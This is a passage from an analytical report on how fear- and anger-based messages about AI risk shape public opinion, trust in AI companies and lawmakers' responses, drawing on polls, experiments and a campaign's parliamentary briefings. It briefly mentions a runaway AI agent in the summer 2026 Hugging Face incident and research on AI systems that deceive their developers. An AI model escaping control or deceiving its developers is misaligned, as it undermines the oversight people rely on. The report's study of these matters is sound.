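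Their evidence of anger is informal. They write that many Americans hate AI "with a visceral passion", citing comments respondents left at the end of the survey. They didn't formally code these comments, and people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to leave one.

UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* draws on a December 2025 survey by the research group Diffusion, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. In the survey, 69% were concerned about AI's future, 19% were excited, and 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. People who had left the governing Labour Party since the 2024 election were more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Of those who had left, the ones who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and the ones who didn't tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

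Concern about AI may simply be common among people who are unhappy with the government for other reasons, so this does not necessarily show that anger about AI is changing votes. Labour had lost more than half of its 2024 voters by the time of the survey, far more than AI alone is likely to explain. Anger about AI may still have played a part, since about 68% of people thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and people in the focus groups complained about billionaires.

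UK Compass also reports a test in which people rated five policy messages from 0 to 100 as they listened. The highest-scoring messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. The Larkfield story would have all three features if it ended with a call for licensing. But because the best messages combined these features, the test can't show how much the blame contributed. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan scored well at first but lost support when people thought them over.

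### Before and after the summer of 2026

By mid-August, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident was public. In September a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Landymore reported. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

The table shows questions that pollsters asked more than once. The figures on regulation and data centres come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and those on the end of humanity come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

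| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February to March 2026) | 68% (June to July 2026) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February to March 2026) | 61% (June to July 2026) |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
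| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Only the question about day-to-day life allows a comparison between the months just before the summer and the weeks just after it, and the answers barely changed. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the March figure as a clear increase on the previous year. A runaway AI agent may not change what people expect from the chatbot they use at work, so answers to this question could stay the same even if fear of a catastrophe changed a lot.

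Much of the shift toward negative views of AI came earlier. In Quinnipiac's trend tables, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

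The Annenberg surveys are the most precise, because 1,241 of the same people answered both times. Among them, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points. The belief that the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points, so support for regulation in general may not have changed. The second survey ended on 19 July, however, before most of the summer's news.

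Comparing results from different pollsters doesn't settle whether opinion has changed, because the answer depends on how "not sure" responses are treated. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which the figure was 64%. The two figures are almost the same, but Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in February and about 65% did in September, an apparent fall of ten points.

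In November 2025, one could still claim that public concern about losing control of AI was stagnant. YouGov's figures cast doubt on that claim for liberals, whose concern about AI ending humanity has risen by 19 points since 2023, but not for conservatives. The figures can't settle the matter, because the whole rise could have come after November 2025, and because people can worry that AI will end humanity through war or terrorism without thinking that anyone will lose control of it. A proper check would repeat an older question about loss of control in the same words.

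### Fear, anger or party politics?

If concern did rise during the summer, news that contained both a threat and a culprit may have caused it. The researcher who left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone and accused the company of recklessness. The Hugging Face story also contained both, and Amodei's call for a slowdown could have frightened some people and angered others.

The polls also don't show whether anxiety or anger rose over the summer. Gallup asked only young people about these emotions, finished in early March, and has not repeated the questions since.

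Party politics is another explanation. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The figures were 68% and 56% in late July (YouGov, 2026), and 76% and 54% in the September AP-NORC poll. The gap between the parties went from 5 points to 12 and then 22. A typical poll includes around 500 people from each party, so the change from 5 to 12 points could be chance, and the 22-point gap comes from a different pollster. If the gap is really growing, one possible reason is that anger strengthens people's existing loyalties, as affective intelligence theory holds.

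A simpler reason is that voters were following their leaders. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that President Trump had opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. A Republican who took the president's side, or a Democrat who took the opposite one, would have widened the gap without feeling any more afraid or angry. The midterm campaign, in which data centres had become an issue, gave both more reason to take sides.

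Annenberg interviews the same people more than once. If it added Gallup's statements about anxiety and anger, researchers could see whether people who became angrier also became more supportive of fining companies, and whether those who became more anxious became more supportive of a pause. Comparing each person's answers over time would rule out explanations based on lasting differences between people, such as a general dislike of big business. But a news story could still change someone's feelings and policy views separately, so researchers would need to run an experiment alongside the poll.

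## How fear and anger bear on trust in AI companies

Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) note in *Feeling and Believing* that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. People judging an AI company this way would ask whether it can control its systems, tells the truth about them, and cares enough about the public to put safety before profit.

The two hospital messages give readers different reasons for distrust. Learning that nobody can control powerful AI gives readers a reason to doubt every company's ability, while learning that Larkfield's managers ignored two warnings gives them a reason to doubt that those managers cared.

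### Whom frightened people trust

Fear could lead people to trust AI companies as experts or to distrust them as the source of the danger. In the chapter "Don't Worry, Be Trusting?" of their book *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian argue that anxiety raises trust in people who seem able to deal with a threat and can lower trust in those who seem responsible for it.

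They described two of their experiments for Good Authority, a political science website. In 2010 they had 156 students at the University of Texas write about H1N1, the flu strain behind the previous year's pandemic. Half wrote about what worried them and half wrote down their thoughts. In 2011 a representative sample of 600 Americans read an invented news story about a smallpox outbreak in Cleveland, set either in the present or 25 years earlier. In both experiments, people then rated their trust in more than a dozen individuals and organisations, including doctors, the tax authorities and Oprah Winfrey.

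Anxious people trusted medical experts more in both studies. Readers of the story about a current smallpox outbreak were 12 percentage points more likely to place high trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 10 points more likely to place it in the health department and 9 points more likely to place it in the Food and Drug Administration. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error for these differences is around eight points, so the smallest increase only slightly exceeds it. Trust in the president and the tax authorities didn't change.

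The smallpox stories differed in more than the anxiety they caused. The CDC has an urgent job during an outbreak, and that might affect how even a calm reader rates it. But the H1N1 task also raised trust in experts, without giving students any new facts, so anxiety probably explains at least part of the result.

Anxiety did not lower trust in anyone in either health experiment, but nobody had a reason to blame the CDC for smallpox. Many Americans do see immigration as a failure of government. In *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, Albertson and Gadarian report that people anxious about immigration, including Democrats, trusted Republican politicians more and Democratic ones, such as President Obama, less. They attribute this to voters thinking Republicans handled immigration better.

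Some of the immigration experiments used advertisements with alarming images and frightening music. Democrats who saw them did not become more supportive of restricting immigration, but Democrats who had written down their own worries did. People may resist a frightening message when it is obviously meant to persuade them, which would be a problem for campaign groups that put their names on their warnings.

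AI companies don't fit either case neatly. They are more like a laboratory that let smallpox escape and also makes the best vaccine. An anxious person could reasonably want the laboratory's scientists to advise on vaccination but want someone else to take the virus away. Similarly, a frightening message about AI might make people trust the companies more to explain the risks but less to decide what to build. A survey that measured only overall trust in AI companies would not detect either change if the two cancelled out.

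*The Influence of Emotion on Trust* (Myers and Tingley, 2016) gives a reason to expect fear to lower trust. The experiment used the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, the sum grows, and the second player decides how much to return. Myers and Tingley concluded that anxiety made people less trusting, while anger and guilt had no effect. Anxious people tend to feel uncertain, which may make them less willing to rely on someone else's honesty.

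That conclusion depends on a mediation analysis, which Myers and Tingley used because tasks meant to arouse one emotion usually arouse others too. Without it, they say, anxiety would have appeared to increase trust. The result is weak evidence because its direction depends on the method of analysis. It is also compatible with Albertson and Gadarian's findings, because a stranger in a money game, unlike the CDC, can't protect people from what they fear.

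### How anger lowers trust

The evidence that anger lowers trust comes mainly from five experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer. The researchers aroused emotions unrelated to the person participants would later judge. In most of the experiments, participants described an event that had made them feel a strong emotion, such as anger, and then rated a co-worker or acquaintance on ten questions, such as how likely that person was to repay a $40 loan. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 in four of the experiments.

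| Participants | Source of the emotion | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| 120 people at a train station | Writing about an event | Angry 4.05, sad 5.06, happy 5.78 |
| 161 people at a train station | Writing about an event | Angry 4.47, guilty 5.07, proud 5.12, grateful 5.74 |
| About half of 107 students, given no reminder | Film clips | Angry 4.87, happy 5.44 |
| The other half, given a reminder that clips affect emotions | Film clips | Angry 5.33, happy 5.39 |
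| About half of 175 students, who rated someone they didn't know well | Writing about an event or a classroom | Angry 4.45, neutral 5.06, grateful 5.77 |

Anger reduced trust much more than sadness or guilt did, so feeling bad doesn't fully explain the effect. Dunn and Schweitzer attribute the difference to who seems to be in control. Angry people feel bad about someone else, and they mistake that feeling for information about the person they are judging. Sad people tend to blame circumstances, and guilty people blame themselves. In the remaining experiment, with 64 people, briefly recalling an infuriating event without describing it did not reduce trust, which suggests that people had to become angry, not just think about anger.

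Only the last experiment in the table had a neutral group. In that experiment, anger lowered trust by 0.61 points, about a tenth of the scale, among half of the students. It made no difference among the other half, who rated someone they knew well.

None of the five experiments tested fear. Dunn and Schweitzer expected anxiety to spill over into a wide range of judgments because they thought it isn't strongly tied to anyone's control. If so, anxiety should lower trust too, but Albertson and Gadarian found the opposite for doctors and health agencies.

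In the film experiment, students who read a reminder that clips can influence emotions stopped marking down the young man they were judging, although they were just as angry. Readers of the Larkfield message already know why they are angry, so they too may not hold that anger against a rival company. They could still trust the rival less because they infer that the whole industry cuts corners. To test whether inference or misdirected anger explains a loss of trust, a researcher could tell half the readers that an outside inspector had found no such faults at Larkfield's competitors. If those readers' trust in the competitors still fell, that would weaken the case for inference and strengthen the case for misdirected anger.

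Familiarity may matter as well. Someone who uses one company's chatbot every day may have a settled opinion of the company that anger about something unrelated won't change. But news of the company's own misconduct could change even a long-standing customer's opinion.

Anger can also reduce trust in government. Before the 2016 election, the political scientist Steven Webster had about 3,300 registered American voters each write about a time they were very angry, a time they were very angry about politics, a time they had thought about politics, or their breakfast. He reported in an article for the Center for Politics that both anger groups agreed more than the breakfast group that the national government is unresponsive to the public. Thinking about politics without being asked about anger had no such effect.

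People who wrote about anger in general, often over divorces or their children's schools, became more negative about the government than those who wrote about political anger. They also used more angry words, so Webster concluded that the amount of anger matters more than its target. A campaign that makes people angry with Larkfield might therefore make them think worse of the government that would have to regulate it.

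### Blame in corporate crises

Researchers who study corporate crises start from the idea that people blame a company more for harm it could have prevented than for harm in which it was also a victim, as when an outsider tampers with its products. The Larkfield message describes a preventable crisis, except in the version where no engineer could have found the fault.

*Within- and between-person(s) emotional reactions toward crisis communication* (2021) reports an experiment that made a similar comparison, between a crisis caused by human error and one caused by an organisation's misconduct. Reading about misconduct made people angrier. The experiment also varied what people then learned about the company's good works. Those that were a close fit helped to reduce sadness and possibly anger. An AI company that pays for safety research after an accident might therefore soften the reaction,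 but sadness seems easier to reduce than anger.

Anger can also lead people to blame a company more. In *Media-induced emotions and message sidedness in corporate crises*, Kong, Tao and Chen (2024) showed 161 Americans news coverage of a crisis with an ambiguous cause. Readers of coverage written to make them angry held the company more responsible, and thought worse of it, than readers of coverage written to make them sad. In a mediation analysis, blame accounted for the whole difference in how people evaluated the company and how willing they were to support it.

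A company's reputation can therefore suffer even when the facts don't establish that it was at fault. Many AI incidents are ambiguous in this way, since outsiders often can't tell whether an engineer could have foreseen what a system did. But only about 80 people read each kind of coverage, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the size of the effect. The experiment also compared anger with sadness rather than fear, so it can't show whether a frightening article would have damaged the company less.

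A frightening text may not shift blame. The Doomsday packet, for example, barely changed the developer's rank in responsibility for AI's mistakes. If blame is what damages a company's reputation, such a text would damage it mainly by making the company look unable to control its systems.

### How little trust there is to lose

Few Americans trust AI companies to begin with. In a survey published by Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

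| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic is one of the companies in question, but a company shaping the results in its own favor would be unlikely to choose these. The national margin of error is 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the low figure.

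Independent polls also show negative attitudes, although they measure something slightly different from trust in AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that trust in AI remained low, but this refers to the technology, not the firms. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about how businesses use AI. That question covers any business that uses AI, including the companies that build the models.

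When only 15% of people trust AI companies, no message can lower that share by more than 15 points. If a blame-focused message turned one in five of those people against the companies, trust would fall from 15% to 12%, and an experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. If trust in independent experts fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 43% to about 34%, which an experiment with 500 people per group could detect. Researchers running the smaller experiment might wrongly conclude that blame reduces trust in experts but not in companies.

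Not everyone who lacks trust in AI companies actively distrusts them. Anthropic's figures count people who answered "don't know" among the 85% who didn't express trust, and some of them could still become hostile. A question with seven possible answers would show movement from mild doubt to strong distrust, which a simple percentage hides. People who use AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, have more trust to lose, because they trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did.

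Many people already want accountability, so a blame-focused message also has limited room to increase that demand. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, more than chose any other option. Slowing AI development for safety was a top-three choice for 27%.

### Trust and support for slowing AI

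A message that changes trust may not change policy preferences. The most detailed analysis of the link between the two is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,099 American adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, collected from May to July 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

Each measure combined several questions. Trust in companies, for instance, covered general trust, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its versions. Support for slowing AI covered government regulation and public campaigns. Support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Neither policy measure covers a pause, because a slowdown lets development continue and a ban has no end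 date.

The table shows how strongly each kind of trust, and perceived risk, predicted policy support after Bullock and colleagues controlled for the other listed attitudes and people's backgrounds. A value of 0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that attitude were 0.20 standard deviations more supportive.

| Attitude | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk included | Bans | Bans, with risk included |
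|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Once Bullock and colleagues accounted for it, trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. Distrust of the companies may lead people to see more danger and therefore want bans, or seeing danger may lead people to distrust the companies. The survey can't show which, and Bullock and colleagues say that finding out would take experiments.

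Bullock and colleagues asked directly about trust in governments, and people who reported more trust tended to support slowing AI less (a simple correlation of −0.28). These people also tended to trust AI companies more (a correlation of 0.68 with the company measure). Bullock and colleagues write that people with more trust in the government favour regulation, but the positive figures in the table appear only in comparisons between people who trust companies and AI equally.

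This matters if anger reduces trust in both institutions, as Webster's experiment suggests it could. Suppose a blame-focused message lowered trust in AI companies and trust in government by 0.3 standard deviations each, and changed nothing else. If the figures without perceived risk described causes, the change in support for slowing AI would be:

(−0.27 × −0.3) + (0.23 × −0.3) = 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.012

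The two effects would almost cancel out, leaving support for bans 0.027 lower. A campaign that attacks companies to win support for strict rules may therefore need to protect people's confidence in the regulator.

However, the measure of government trust included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which are closer to efficacy than to trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question about trust, the link between trust and support for slowing AI shrank from 0.23 to 0.09. Believing that regulation can work seems to matter more than trusting the government. Webster measured whether people thought the government listened, not whether they thought it could enforce a law.

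Newer figures partly fit the older analysis. In Anthropic's survey, the heaviest AI users trusted AI companies more and were much less likely to want AI slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. Trust in companies may reduce support for slowing AI without reducing support for regulation, though heavy users also tend to be younger, male and better educated.

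In the 2023 AIMS survey, people trusted companies slightly more than governments, with average ratings of 3.42 and 3.09 out of 7. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey, slightly more people trusted the federal government than AI companies. This doesn't prove that trust in companies fell relative to government, because the AIMS survey measured trust in parts of AI systems, while Anthropic asked about trust in making decisions. Both surveys were also done before the security incidents of summer 2026, which could have changed trust in either direction.

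### When the companies give the warning

The catastrophe-focused message is more complicated when an AI company delivers it, because the heads of several leading companies have warned of disaster while continuing to build more capable systems.

Such warnings can be read as candid. A company that cared only about sales would tell customers its products were safe, so an admission of danger seems more believable because it could hurt the company. Anthropic's survey announcement offers some support for this reading. The company published the unflattering trust figure and pointed to its own proposals for mandatory independent safety tests and for government power to block or recall dangerous AI. Those rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors.

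Others see the warnings as self-serving. Warning that a system could end the world also suggests that it is powerful enough to be worth buying, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small rival can. Supporting regulation is also popular, so a company may improve its image by proposing rules that it doesn't expect to become law. Anthropic's proposals are consistent with this reading too, because they don't reveal the company's motives.

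The public can't easily tell a false alarm from an honest warning, and political theory explains why. In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, Albertson and Gadarian discuss a mathematical model by Arthur Lupia and Jesse Menning in which politicians can win support for bad policies by raising false alarms. This works best when the threat is distant, abstract or ambiguous, because citizens don't get the feedback that would expose the falsehood. The threat of human extinction by AI is all three. But the model shows only that a leader could get away with a false alarm, and an honest company would have just as much trouble proving that its warning was true.

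There is a little evidence on how audiences react to companies' candour about risk. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were unconvinced by warnings from company leaders. Kong and colleagues tested something close to candour by comparing a company's one-sided response to its crisis with a two-sided response, which included points against the company. The two-sided response reduced blame less among saddened readers and did no better among angry ones. Admitting weaknesses may therefore help a company less than it hopes, although the company in this study was defending itself after a crisis, not warning of one in advance.

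An experiment could test the two readings by varying who gives the warning and whether Larkfield gives up profit at the same time. All readers would see the same statement that a future AI system might escape human control. It would come from an independent scientist, from Larkfield's chief executive, or from the chief executive as he cancels a profitable launch. Readers would then rate separately how honest Larkfield is, how well it can control its systems, and how consistently it puts safety before profit.

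If people see costly warnings as candid, they should rate the executive who cancels the launch as more honest than the one who only talks. They might still doubt that his company can control its product, since he has just said that it may not be able to. Someone who thinks he is honest but unable to control his product has more reason to support a pause than someone who thinks he is exaggerating to impress investors, even if both report the same level of trust in AI companies.

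## How legislators and officials respond

Almost all the participants in the experiments and surveys described so far were members of the public. Legislators and officials, who decide whether an AI company needs a licence or has to stop work, may respond differently because they have voting records to defend, hear from lobbyists and have seen some laws fail. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees, notes that researchers know little about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI.

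A message about AI risk could influence legislators by frightening or angering them directly, or by frightening or angering voters, to whom legislators then respond. A campaign aimed at legislators needs meetings with a few hundred people, while one aimed at voters needs a very large audience.

### Stories and expert information by email

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six randomly assigned emails inviting them to a webinar on AI that December. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and included a fact sheet. A control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. Some emails framed AI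 in terms of the economy and international competition, and others in terms of social and ethical issues.

Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised this engagement by about 30% compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by about as much. The ethical and economic frames were equally effective, regardless of the legislator's party.

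The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 of every 100 legislators in the control group had clicked a link, a 30% increase would mean 13 of every 100. Some of the increase may have come from the links themselves, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting than a think tank's home page. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and expert information, because both gave legislators something about AI to open.

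Engagement is also different from support for a policy. A legislator who opposes regulation has a good reason to attend a webinar on it, and a staff member may have clicked the link instead of the legislator. Schiff and Schiff did not ask anyone which laws they supported.

The researchers also did not try to evoke fear or anger, or measure either. The Williams story has a victim and somebody at fault, so it may have angered some readers. Another story, about growing competition from China, may have alarmed some. The two frames did equally well, so there is no sign that either emotion is better at getting a legislator's attention, but readers may have felt neither.

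Legislators in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, and so did those from states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Interest may therefore have been highest where the subject was new, and it is no longer new in most states.

### When a story backfires

Stories did worse in a similar experiment on childcare, a more familiar subject. In late 2019, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues tested messages on 623 state legislators (*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, 2021). One group read a story about a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. A second group read the same argument for state funding without the couple, a third read a combination of the two, and a control group read nothing.

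The table compares legislators who read the story with the control group. All four outcomes use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three childcare policies | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention to promote them, for example by introducing them for debate | −0.36 | 0.044 |
| Agreement with arguments for them | −0.30 | 0.063 |
| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | 0.022 |

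Every difference went against the policies, but support for them did not fall significantly. The fall in intentions was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.7 points. Winett and colleagues had predicted that the story would help, and they tested several outcomes, so the apparent harm could partly be chance. The results are stronger evidence that the story failed to persuade than that it did harm.

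The same messages had increased support among the general public in a study that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so legislators may have been thinking of their own records. Legislators also have to consider budgets. They use stories to win arguments themselves, which may make them suspicious of other people's stories. The story reduced agreement with the arguments for the policies more among Republicans than among other legislators, perhaps because it emphasised fairness to families with the fewest resources.

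The two experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A legislator could open a story out of curiosity and finish it less convinced. For example, one who had voted on hospital budgets might read about Larkfield and wonder why the hospital had no backup computers. The childcare study wasn't about fear or anger, but it shows that a campaign can't assume a message tested on voters will work on their representatives.

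Abendroth-Dias's conference paper *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* drew on 1,375 people in the European Union and the United States, including policymakers, advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. Interviews with 65 AI experts and government officials helped to shape a survey experiment with the other 1,310 participants. Each participant in the experiment read about one randomly assigned risk: disinformation, job losses or the safety of children online.

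Disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' views on regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more strongly, so their support had less room to increase. Political affiliation, gender and familiarity with AI predicted support. People unfamiliar with AI were less satisfied with what their government had done about it and were sceptical of letting developers innovate with little oversight.

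The abstract reports no separate results for policymakers and the public, so it doesn't show whether the two groups responded differently. The three descriptions also differed in topic, and Abendroth-Dias did not vary how severe a harm was or who was to blame for it. Child safety may have influenced conservatives because it angered them, frightened them or was something they already considered the government's job.

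### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

The fullest account of how legislators respond to a catastrophe-focused message comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. About two-fifths of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, a third for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

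At these meetings, ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a short public statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It also warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and members of parliament who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

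*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers briefed signed the statement. A year later, the share was about 48.5% and the statement had 125 supporters, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). The 48.5% figure excludes lawmakers who signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

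These figures show that a message about extinction doesn't make lawmakers as a group refuse to engage. ControlAI had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have signed after a different message. The lawmakers who accepted a 45-minute meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. Some might have signed just as readily after hearing about fake pornography or lost jobs.

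The briefings also contained much more than a warning. García Martínez showed lawmakers the list of eminent people who had signed an earlier statement on extinction, then compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before use. She brought press articles and polls, described research on AI systems that deceive their developers, and tried to build a relationship with the lawmakers. Some reacted to the list with surprise or discomfort, the closest thing to fear in her account.

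Colleagues who had already signed also seem to have influenced other lawmakers. She writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread through introductions. The meeting figures support her account. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. If each was with one lawmaker and 48.5% of them signed, briefings won about 78 of the 125 supporters, and more than a third signed without a briefing having persuaded them first. The rise in the share signing after a briefing, from one in three to nearly one in two, could reflect colleagues' influence, a better presentation, more alarming news, or early contacts who took months to decide.

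lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rate its recruitment of politicians among the fastest. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The ranking depends on which politicians are counted. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained the support of 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI had roughly 46 after 16 months, and the rest of its supporters were in the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and famous backers, so ControlAI's result may be more impressive. But comparing a campaign on Europe with one on AI can't show how much talk of extinction contributed to ControlAI's recruitment.

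### What lawmakers did with the warning

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, complaining of going home "very aware" but with no idea how to act. Others were defeatist, asking how governments that couldn't remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. Witte's model predicts both reactions when people are shown a threat without a remedy. García Martínez now tells lawmakers earlier in the meeting what they can do.

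A frightening message may work better on lawmakers than on the public, because lawmakers can question a minister or propose an amendment. But a single backbencher has little power over a government and none over companies abroad.

Some parliamentarians also suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment, much as conservatives in the American focus groups distrusted them. ControlAI responds by citing scientists with no product to sell and employees who gave up valuable shares to speak freely. This response relies on the credibility of the people giving the warning and has little to do with how frightening the warning is.

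The statement reports other people's views about extinction and calls for regulation that the government had already promised, so a lawmaker could sign it without committing to a pause, even while thinking extinction very unlikely. ControlAI later asked for more, and in September 2026 more than 70 members of the two houses urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined to support the bill.

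In May, 93 members of the two houses had supported the milder statement. Some may have found a ban too strong or not signed the letter in time. Still, a good number of lawmakers who heard the warning were willing to support one of the most restrictive policies proposed. It would be hard to get such a clear sign of commitment from a public survey, because respondents don't put their names and careers behind their answers.

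### Party and the choice of policy

American surveys suggest that legislators of both parties can share a concern about AI and still want different laws. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023.

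| View | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | State legislators | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is better than lighter oversight or self-regulation | State legislators | 67% | 38% |
| The government should regulate AI | Local officials, 2022 | 75% | 43% |
| The government should regulate AI | Local officials, 2023 | 84% | 68% |

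Among the state legislators, the gap between the parties was 6 points on concern and 29 points on formal regulation. Only about 2% of those invited took part, including roughly 40 Democrats, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance, though the 29-point gap probably isn't. Hatz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample of local officials, whose party had more to do with which policies they supported than with the effects they expected from AI.

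Roniger noticed a similar gap between concern and support for policy among Republican members of the public, so a message that raises concern may not overcome a legislator's objection to a particular law.

But opinions about policy can change quickly. Local officials' support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% in a year, far more than chance would explain. Over the same period, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Republicans' views changed most, and the gap between the parties halved.

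Affective intelligence theory would predict such a narrowing between the parties if ChatGPT and the news about it had frightened officials, because the theory holds that fear weakens party habits. But the gap may also have narrowed because Democrats had less room to move, and Hatz and colleagues measured expectations, not fear. They also can't rule out that other events that year caused the change. Officials who had never thought about AI may well have formed an opinion once they had used it. Across the two surveys, 52% of officials said they weren't well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

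### How blame can divide a legislature

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislatures debated AI laws, and their cases suggest that blame-focused messages are risky. A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called the problem theoretical, and the bill narrowly passed out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then focused on the fact that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. After he dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

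The reverse happened in Illinois. A 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews had support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race lost the support of a bloc of Republicans. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers that use AI passed on a party-line vote, with insurance companies and civil rights groups on opposite sides.

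An accusation of racial bias is a claim that somebody is being wronged, so it tends to bring an existing quarrel into the debate more than a complaint about secret software does. If the same holds for AI accidents, a story about Larkfield's greed might divide legislators who already disagree about big business, while a story about a machine nobody understands might not. When asked whose advice mattered on AI, Republican state legislators in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, so they might be harder to turn against Larkfield.

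However, these cases don't show the effect of blame alone. The Idaho bill became weaker when its supporters changed their argument, and the Illinois law became stricter, so legislators may have been responding to what the bills required. A campaign may also gain less from unanimous support for a weak law than from a narrow majority for a strong one.

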